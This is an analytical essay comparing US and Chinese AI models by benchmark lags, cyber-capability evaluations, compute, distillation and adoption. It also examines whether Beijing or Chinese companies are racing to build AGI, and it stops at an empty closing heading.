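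The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. These figures run to the end of 2025, so they exclude the later models V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

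Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) gives a shorter figure, an average of four months since January, for the best open-weight models against the best closed ones. This isn't quite a comparison of China with the United States, although most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The figure also depends on a lenient rule. To account for the margin of error in each score, Epoch redraws its benchmark results at random many times and recalculates the scores. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the redraws. Using Epoch's best estimate of each score instead would give a lag of six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests that four months is on the low side, because Epoch compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight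 months apart.

Companies release models at intervals, so any single estimate of the lag is imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out in April 2026, above GPT-5, released the previous August, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November. One could fairly call it eight or five months behind, depending on which of the two it is compared with.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July with results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (tasks in which a model takes many steps on its own). None tested cyber skills, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and the analyst considered none a serious test of mathematics.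 Using early results from Epoch as well as Moonshot's, the analyst estimated that K3 scored about 155.5 on Epoch's index, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind US models. Fitting smooth trend lines to both countries' models instead gave a gap of six months.

The same analyst also measured K3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking that gives 58 per cent of its weight to agentic work and short coding tasks. On that index, K3 was only about a month and a half behind. Both estimates are for the same model in the same month, so the choice of tests alone made the other estimate more than three times as large.

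### How CAISI turns test results into a score

CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. If a group of students each answer a set of questions, one can use the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and test tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version:

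p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 88 per cent when ability is two units higher. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Since the method estimates difficulty separately, it can compare models that took different tests, and it doesn't penalise a model for attempting harder tasks.

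CAISI reports ability in points, and every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model with a 50 per cent chance has odds of 1 and a model with a 90 per cent chance has odds of 9. GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power of 2.3 is about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times the odds of solving any given task. (A later report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives the scale as ten times the odds for every 400 points, which would make it 14 times. The tripling is a rounded figure.)

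The gap matters most on tasks that are hard for V4 Pro. If V4 Pro has a 90 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about 99 per cent, and few users would notice the difference. If V4 Pro has a 10 per cent chance, GPT-5.5 has 58 per cent. The 12.5 figure doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is 12.5 times as capable or as likely to succeed.

The table gives CAISI's results in per cent, with the overall score in the last row.

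| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
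| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall score | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and came within a point of it on a fifth, yet its overall score is 199 points lower. Nearly all of the difference comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight, and cyber skills and abstract reasoning have only one test each in the table. If these nine tests were all that counted, those three would carry half the weight. (The overall scores draw on 16 benchmarks, so the true share may be different.)

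### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI may not be neutral, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the rules on chip exports and might like to find that China is behind. CAISI could have picked tests on which V4 Pro did badly, but it says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. It could also have run the model badly, by accident or on purpose, but it used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond.

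That check is less reassuring for agentic tasks. GPQA-Diamond consists of science questions, and a model can answer those well in a set-up that serves it badly on a long programming job. CAISI ran every model in the same basic agent program, with the same limits on how much text it could process. This is fair in one sense, but it may handicap a model whose developer tuned it for a different program. CAISI concedes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably for reasons like this.

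PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, is secret, and so are the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used. Secrecy prevents developers from training on the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the tests. CAISI has promised a full description of PortBench but has not yet published one.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, but 44 per cent on PortBench, a secret one. Opus 4.6 fell less, from 79 to 60, while GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model, fell from 73 to 41. Preparing a model for the public tests could explain drops as large as V4 Pro's and GPT-5.4 mini's. But if one doesn't suspect OpenAI of doing this, it is likelier that PortBench is harder and that both models lack something the largest American ones have.

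The formula also assumes that a single ability explains all the results, which fits an uneven model poorly. Chinese models have been uneven in much the same way for some time. In CAISI's (2025) tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics contest (93 per cent against 92) and almost level on general knowledge, but only 40 per cent against 73.5 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Cybench is public, so that gap can't be explained by the test being secret. The eight-month estimate is an average of subjects in which V4 Pro is nearly level and subjects in which it is well behind, so it depends on CAISI's choice to weight them equally.

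### What a gap of 2.7 per cent means

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464.

Arena rates models with a system like the one used for chess players. With a 39-point lead, the American model is expected to be preferred over the Chinese one in about 56 per cent of comparisons (1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400))).

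The percentage has no such meaning, because it is 39 divided by 1,464, and 1,464 depends on where Arena happened to start its scale. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every expected win rate the same but shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent, while subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8.4 per cent. For the same reason, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

The 56 per cent measures something different from CAISI's score. Arena records which answer people prefer, and most people ask for things that both models do well. They can rarely tell from one answer which model would do better on a task that takes a programmer two days. A model can therefore have a small lead on Arena and still have 12.5 times the odds on CAISI's tasks.

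Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also gives the gap as a percentage, and its figures have fallen quickly. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported in July 2026 that the gap had averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months. By October it was about 3 per cent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The fall is informative if Bloomberg used the same tests throughout. But readers can't convert a gap in scores into months, or into odds of success, without knowing the scale used.

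### Looking backward and looking forward

All the lags above measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. For anyone planning a slowdown, how long China would take to reach the current American level matters more. The two times are equal only if both countries improve at the same speed.

The analyst scaling01 estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on Epoch's index were rising by about 25 points a year and those of Moonshot's by about 14. If Anthropic is 8 points ahead, the backward-looking lag is about four months, the time Anthropic took to gain those points. The forward-looking lag is about seven months, the time Moonshot would need to gain them. Someone who reads "four months behind" as a forecast would therefore expect Moonshot to reach Anthropic's current score about three months too early.

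scaling01 applied this to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, with an estimated score of 161. If the trends continued, China as a whole would reach 161 in March 2027, and Moonshot alone would do so in late December 2026. The analyst counts from the announcement of Mythos, which gives 11 months and 8.6 months. Counted from K3's release in July, the waits are nearly eight months and just over five. These are extrapolations of straight lines, and the range for China as a whole runs from the end of December to June. At the start of December, 80,000 Hours still expected China to match Mythos only "within months".

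Release dates distort both kinds of lag. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead to allow for American delays. But nobody outside a Chinese company knows what unreleased models it has.

### Cyber skills

Kimi K3 is the clearest case of a model that is close on average but far behind on something important. In July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested its ability to attack computer systems. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which requires a model to build working attacks from 41 real security flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never got as far as running its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best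 American models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

The testers also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they think would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average and completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten, though the testers had switched off safeguards that are on in those models' public versions. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can break into small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in.

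These results are preliminary. K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores, and the simulated network had no defenders. Still, the results of the two tests are consistent with each other and with earlier results for Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro.

Chinese models' cyber capabilities have been improving too. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, and K3 beat it by six steps on the simulated network. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported on a UK AISI study in which GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

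These tests are more relevant than any general index for people who worry mainly about dangerous capabilities. They show that American models had a substantial lead in mid-2026 and that an open-weight Chinese model could already do some damage.

### Is the gap closing or widening?

China's state-owned China Daily reported on 9 October 2026 that the gap was the narrowest on record, citing Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3 per cent. It credited DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, with narrowing the gap. It also quoted Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, as saying that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the lag was two or three years, and that it had since shrunk to two or three months.

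Seven weeks later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) said Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Zhipu had reportedly postponed releases because it couldn't get enough chips.

The two reports contradict each other less than they seem to. Between them, Anthropic released a stronger model and Artificial Analysis changed its tests, adding some on which Chinese models do worse. The nine-month figure is also a forecast. Tom's Hardware started from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and added the further time Chinese companies might fall behind as American companies make distillation harder. Mozilla's estimate is itself imprecise, since a September headline in Tom's Hardware, *China's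 open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gave it as four months.

Estimates of the lag in months have changed much less than these headlines. Epoch puts the average since 2023 at seven months. K3 was five or six months behind in July, by scaling01's estimate. A later Epoch comparison, cited by Tom's Hardware, put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and 80,000 Hours put the lag at six and a half months in December. CAISI estimated eight months for V4 Pro but used different tests, so the drop from eight months to five between V4 Pro and K3 doesn't show that China gained three months. The lag shrinks when a Chinese company releases a strong model and grows when an American one does, and so far there is little sign that it is falling steadily towards zero. No measurement yet shows that it has grown to nine months.

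### Compute

The American advantage in compute is much larger than one might expect from a lag of six or seven months. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, IFP looked at how capability has grown with compute in the past and concluded that this advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the advantage adds a little over three months to the lead.

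Other comparisons of compute give different ratios. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, put the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74 per cent and the Chinese share at 14 per cent. The second ratio is only about five to one, but it covers whole countries, including companies that don't train frontier models.

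The explanation of the lag depends heavily on which ratio is used. By IFP's rule, a ratio of 16 implies a lag of 13 months. The measured lag is about half that, so something else must be helping China. A ratio of five implies about eight months, which is close to the measured lag and leaves little to explain. The ratio between leading laboratories is probably the better one to use, because those laboratories train the models being compared, but it has to be estimated because they don't publish their chip holdings.

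China could do much less AI computing with only the chips it makes itself. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards in 2026 to use for AI. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data to rented servers there over the internet could have taken months.

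Chinese chips aren't about to replace these. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT does 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin does 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the work. Rubin also has twice the memory and moves data about five times as fast. Huawei struggles to get enough fast memory too, and used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026.

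Compute also affects how much use a country can make of a model. If China matched the best American model tomorrow, American companies with 16 times the compute could still run about 16 times as many copies. This hardly matters for a single hacker with a stolen password, who may need only one copy, but it matters much more for automating research.

### Distillation

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, told the Senate that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts to distil its models in more than 16 million exchanges (Toner, 2026). She noted that the companies were breaching Anthropic's terms of service. The scale has since grown, and in September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying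 American AI*.

IFP estimates that China's disadvantage in compute alone should put its models 13 months behind, and that distillation reduces that gap by about six and a half months. By IFP's rule, six and a half months equals two doublings of compute, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

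There is little direct evidence for this. A small DeepSeek model went from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples, which shows that distillation works. But the examples came from DeepSeek's own best model, which was far stronger than the small one. Kimi K3 would be trained on the output of models only a few months ahead of it, and would presumably gain less from each example. IFP calibrated its estimate partly on experiments of this kind because it had no better evidence.

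Some people who train models doubt that distillation matters so much. Beren (2026), writing from Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point. The large gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which a company has to do for itself. Chinese companies could also pay Chinese experts to write the data, but copying a model is cheaper and easier. On this view, stopping distillation completely would raise their costs and delay them, though perhaps by less than six months. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reviewed what Anthropic said the three firms had done and judged the likely effect "very mixed", while acknowledging that nobody knows how much use went undetected.

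Distillation probably helps most in programming. About 13 million of the first 16 million exchanges came from MiniMax's work on agentic coding, and ChinaTalk thinks programming is where Chinese models are closest to American ones. Coding ability is also hard to protect from distillation. Anthropic can hide its model's reasoning, but a customer who uses the model to write software has to see which files it edits and which tests it runs. Distillation may help less with hacking, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against it and so give a distiller less to copy. That might be part of the reason K3 did poorly on ExploitBench, though nobody seems to have tested this.

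A company that relies on copying may find it hard to overtake the companies it copies. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the reported reasons included fear of the White House and his belief that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but was unlikely to let ByteDance surpass it. If distillation closes half of the gap that the shortage of compute would otherwise cause, then the measured lag of six or seven months depends partly on American companies' security. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make this point in a LessWrong post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States, and ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

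### Adoption in the economy

People who think China is ahead in AI often mean that it uses AI more. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, said in October 2026 that China was many steps ahead in bringing AI into the real economy. An article carried in Russian by the Azerbaijani news site Minval argues that he and most observers are wrong. After DeepSeek released R1, the press reported that Chinese hospitals, state companies and local governments were rushing to install it. Some months later, analysts found that many had bought a stand-alone machine with the model on it but hadn't connected it to the software they used. Small hospitals often lacked the systems to collect the data the model needed, and some, especially in the countryside, still kept patient records on paper. In the United States, 95 per cent of doctors use electronic records.

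The article also reports that American companies use cloud computing more than twice as much as Chinese ones, and that the American market for business software is about ten times as large. These differences are good reasons to expect faster adoption in the United States, but they don't measure it. Some of the article's data is also old. Its international ranking of cloud services dates from 2022, and its comparison of research partnerships between universities and companies covers 2015 to 2019. The targets in China's AI Plus plan, which people often cite for the other side of the argument, are even weaker evidence.

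Figures on use of the models themselves are mixed. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between different companies' models, with about 85 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in the 30 days to early October. But OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the service attracts people who compare prices. American chatbots are well ahead. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice that every week. Open weights don't guarantee popularity. In the month after its release, people downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking only a tenth as often as they had DeepSeek's R1, and less than a twentieth as often as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss.

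Low cost would help Chinese models spread, but their reputation for being far cheaper comes in large part from comparisons with more capable American models. The difference is smaller when the American model has similar ability. CAISI compared the cost of running V4 Pro and one such model, GPT-5.4 mini, on seven benchmarks. V4 Pro was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

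This matters to people such as Farrell Gregory, who expect good-enough products to win markets, even though it doesn't bring Chinese models closer to the frontier. A company that wants to sort invoices has little reason to pay more for a model that is eight months ahead. In their view, it is more useful to compare how many Chinese and American firms of the same size and industry use AI for daily work, but the evidence so far consists mostly of cloud subscriptions, download counts and government targets.

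## Whether China is racing to build AGI

Test scores can show how good Chinese models are, but not whether anyone in China is trying to build AGI before the United States does. Critics of the race narrative mostly accept the scores but deny that China is racing. Whether they are right depends on whether "China" means the government or the companies, and on what counts as racing, because a government can want AGI eventually without making sacrifices to get it first.

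### The 2024 commission report

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published an annual report whose top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely replied the same day in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, which the LessWrong contributor later listed among the bad predictions.

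Lovely searched the report for evidence for Helberg's claim and found only a few references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He found little about China's own aims beyond summaries of its wish for an AI industry that could withstand American restrictions. Helberg didn't answer Lovely's request for comment.

Lovely also found basic mistakes. The commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. It defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Lovely pointed out that matching people and surpassing the best of them are different goals, so it isn't clear what the proposed project would have to achieve.

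The mistakes are embarrassing, but only the missing evidence has any bearing on what China is doing. Commissioners who wanted Congress to fund a new Manhattan Project had every reason to publish their best evidence of a Chinese one, so they probably had none they could publish. They may have seen secret intelligence, but a simpler explanation is that Helberg treated China's well-known wish to lead in AI as a wish to reach AGI first.

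China does want to lead in AI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* notes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". According to OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, the State Council's 2017 plan aimed to keep up with competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields of AI by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. OpenAI's claim is a fair reading of those goals if it is about AI in general.

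Lovely looked at the plan's economic targets to see whether its drafters expected anything like AGI. They wanted an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. He cites a forecast of $155 billion for the Chinese AI market in 2030 and $224 billion for the American one. He concluded that Beijing was planning for ordinary industrial growth, whereas some forecasters think AGI could more than double income per person in a year. He left out a second target of 10 trillion yuan for related industries, but that is also a plan for a large industry rather than explosive growth.

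### One term, two translations

The Chinese term that people translate as AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A translator at CSET preferred "general purpose AI", saying that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition. Two CSET specialists, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, disagreed with the translator when Kuo interviewed them for *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*. They say their team studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They add that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept as the English one.

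The term's origin doesn't settle what officials mean by it now. In 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, used it in the published summary of a meeting, and the Party newspaper People's Daily then explained it. Kyle Chan, the Brookings fellow, takes this explanation as a sign that the leadership meant general-purpose AI. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) points out that the newspaper contrasted the term with specialised AI, which can do only particular tasks.

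But the passage he quotes also calls general AI "strong AI" and describes it as generalising as humans do, which sounds much more like AGI. The newspaper's example is a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task, which the best chatbots can arguably do already. The Politburo may therefore have been asking for something between an ordinary chatbot and what OpenAI means by AGI, or it may not have had a precise idea in mind.

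The effects a writer expects from general AI help show whether "AGI" is the right translation. Chan finds that local governments that use the Chinese term promise the same computing centres, data and applications as they do for any other AI, and don't describe a transformed society. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, uses the same term for a system with human-level cognitive abilities, which he expects to lead to superintelligence that improves itself. "AGI" is clearly the right translation for Wu, but probably the wrong one for most city governments.

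### What the plans contain

The table shows how the main policy documents have used the term.

| Date | Document | Wording on general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | One passing reference to research on mathematical models and theories of general AI |
| 2023 | Politburo meeting summary | Uses the term, which People's Daily then contrasts with specialised AI |
| 2023 | Beijing city government measures | Explore new paths to general AI, through robots and brain-inspired systems |
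| 2025 | AI Plus plan | None |
| 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Explore development paths for general AI |

Transformer and Chan both read the absence of AGI from the AI Plus plan as a sign of Beijing's priorities. The Chinese academic Gong Ke agreed in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* that the government puts more weight on adoption, but he added that the plan doesn't mention chips either. Chips are still a priority for Beijing. Chan told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that China has a programme like the Manhattan Project to make its own. The AI Plus plan is about spreading AI through the economy, so it might not mention AGI even if the government badly wanted it.

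The 15th Five-Year Plan is better evidence of whether China is racing to build AGI. It sets national priorities until 2030, and DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) observes that it is the first five-year plan since chatbots became popular and the United States restricted chip sales. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which is true only if one disregards the 2017 plan or translates the same term differently in the two documents.

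The mention is also very short. The drafters encourage work on several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, then add that China should "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, which translated the sentence, counted less than half a sentence on AGI in 140 pages and took this to mean that the drafters didn't understand how important AGI is. One commenter replied that the phrase had been in Chinese plans since 2017. Another answered that a five-year plan matters more because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on carrying it out, so it commits state resources in a way the 2017 plan didn't.

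Both commenters have a point, but a provincial leader can't do much with an instruction to explore, whereas the AI Plus plan gives officials numerical targets for adoption. The five-year plan's sentence also closely resembles one the Beijing city government used in 2023 when asking for robots and brain-inspired systems. If the national planners meant the same thing, they want researchers to look for alternatives to the American method of training ever larger language models. That would show a real interest in AGI, but it would be an odd way to try to win a race that American companies expect to finish in a few years.

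The rest of the plan is open to different readings. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) describes the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" as support for a bid to lead the world in AI, quantum computing and other technologies. Chan links the phrase mainly to semiconductors. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose companies had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models. In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, written before the plan was adopted, Arcesati says Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, but her examples of what planners would back heavily include robots and humanoids.

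Some Chinese officials have argued for a more direct attempt at AGI. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* cites a ChinaTalk account that some delegates called for an AGI "moonshot" at the 2023 annual session of China's legislature. By the 2024 session, most delegates saw AGI as a distant goal with little connection to the country's economic problems. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 may have changed some minds, but the AI Plus plan, published seven months later, still left out AGI.

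### What the companies want

Chinese company leaders speak much more openly about AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", using the English abbreviation. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, said the company's original purpose was to find out what AGI ultimately is. Yang Zhilin says he named Moonshot after his ambition to reach AGI, and the founder of MiniMax has described his company's route to it. Wu went further in autumn 2025, saying that AI would certainly move beyond AGI to superintelligence.

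Company heads in any country have reasons to talk this way, since a grand goal attracts researchers and investors. Chinese executives are also less specific about dates. Chan notes that they don't offer the very short timelines common among American executives, and that a senior DeepSeek researcher who warned about AI taking over human work gave it 10 to 20 years. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. This difference doesn't show that Alibaba is less ambitious, because export controls and scarce capital would limit Chinese companies' spending on chips even if they wanted to race.

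These companies aren't part of the government, but they have close ties to it. Xi met Liang in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang met the founder of MiniMax in early 2026. Zhipu focuses on selling to state customers, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The leadership must therefore know what the companies say they are building, and so far it has let them say it in public. But tolerating a company's goal doesn't mean adopting it, and much the same could be said of Washington. Lovely argued in the comments on *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* that the United States isn't racing to AGI either, but that some American companies are, with varying government support.

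Critics who say that China isn't racing to AGI are usually right about the government but may be wrong about the companies. For someone whose main fear is a system that nobody can control, the companies matter at least as much as the government, because DeepSeek could build such a system without an order from the Politburo.

### The strongest case for a state effort

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) makes the fullest argument that the Chinese government is pursuing AGI. It starts with Xi, who told the Politburo in 2018 that scientists should venture into the uncharted frontiers of AI, and in April 2025 that China should "win the advantage". It then traces how local governments began to promote general AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new general AI institute to build agents with the core cognitive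 abilities of humans. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and offered subsidies to the winners of a competition with more than 300 teams. In 2025 Shanghai divided general AI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

The institute in Beijing is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state pay for research intended to produce AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* reports similar work in Wuhan, where researchers expose AI to real-world problems as a route to general AI. Jamestown argues persuasively that adoption and frontier research support each other. Sales of ordinary AI products can pay for research, so the government's enthusiasm for adoption does not by itself show that it has no interest in AGI.

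Much of the remaining evidence depends on generous readings. Jamestown treats the AI Plus plan as confirmation that AGI is a national goal, although the plan never uses the term. It also cites an industry ministry instruction about "general large models" as evidence, but these are models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, that aren't built for a single industry. It concedes that Xi didn't use the term "AGI" in 2018, but says that his speech presupposed AGI ambitions. If using the term and not using it both count as evidence of an AGI strategy, it is hard to know what would count as evidence against one.

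In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Georgetown researcher Helen Toner found it notable how little the official account of Xi's April 2025 session differed from earlier Party statements. She noted that it mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence, nor even large language models. But another contributor to the same forum concluded that for Xi it was "game on for AI supremacy". Both could be right, since a leader can want supremacy in factories, drones and chips without having AGI in mind.

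State funding is also inconclusive evidence. A new $138 billion national venture capital fund has AI among its targets, but Chan says the priority there is embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. In early 2025, the authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States. They might have done this to protect an AGI project, but they might also have been worried about trade secrets or the arrest of executives.

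The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke, reports that most of China's influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent. They see current methods as a promising step, but probably not enough to reach AGI. ChinaTalk presented a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and gave the sceptic the stronger case, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon, according to an extract in the LessWrong post *Comprehensive up-to-date resources*. Ó hÉigeartaigh has campaigned against the race narrative for years, but ChinaTalk has not, and it took DeepSeek's rise seriously as the believer's best argument.

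### Following without a race

China might reach AGI soon after the United States without having tried to get there first. Gwern commented under Lovely's article that China wasn't investing in a race, summarising what Steve Hsu had reported after meeting investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West, so he wasn't inclined to belittle it. He described a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up with any important development within a few years and make most of the money by producing it more cheaply.

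Speakers at AGI-Next, a conference held in China in early 2026, made similar points. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, said that "once a technical path is validated", Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes do better, as they have with electric cars. Yang Qiang compared AI to the internet, which began in America before Chinese companies used it to build products such as WeChat.

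This is probably the LessWrong contributor's best reply to Lovely. If Chinese laboratories stay six or seven months behind American ones, they will have whatever the American laboratories build after about that long, regardless of Beijing's plans. Anyone estimating when a Chinese company could release a dangerous system should therefore look at the lag first and the policy documents second.

But China's intentions still matter for what the United States should do. If China is waiting for others to prove a method, the United States has less reason to hurry, though China could change its mind. Gwern expected that if an American company demonstrated AGI, Xi would declare a national emergency and start a race of his own. He asked what the United States planned to do with its year or so of supremacy before China caught up. Froman, in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, asks a similar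 question about a lead of six months.

### What racing would look like

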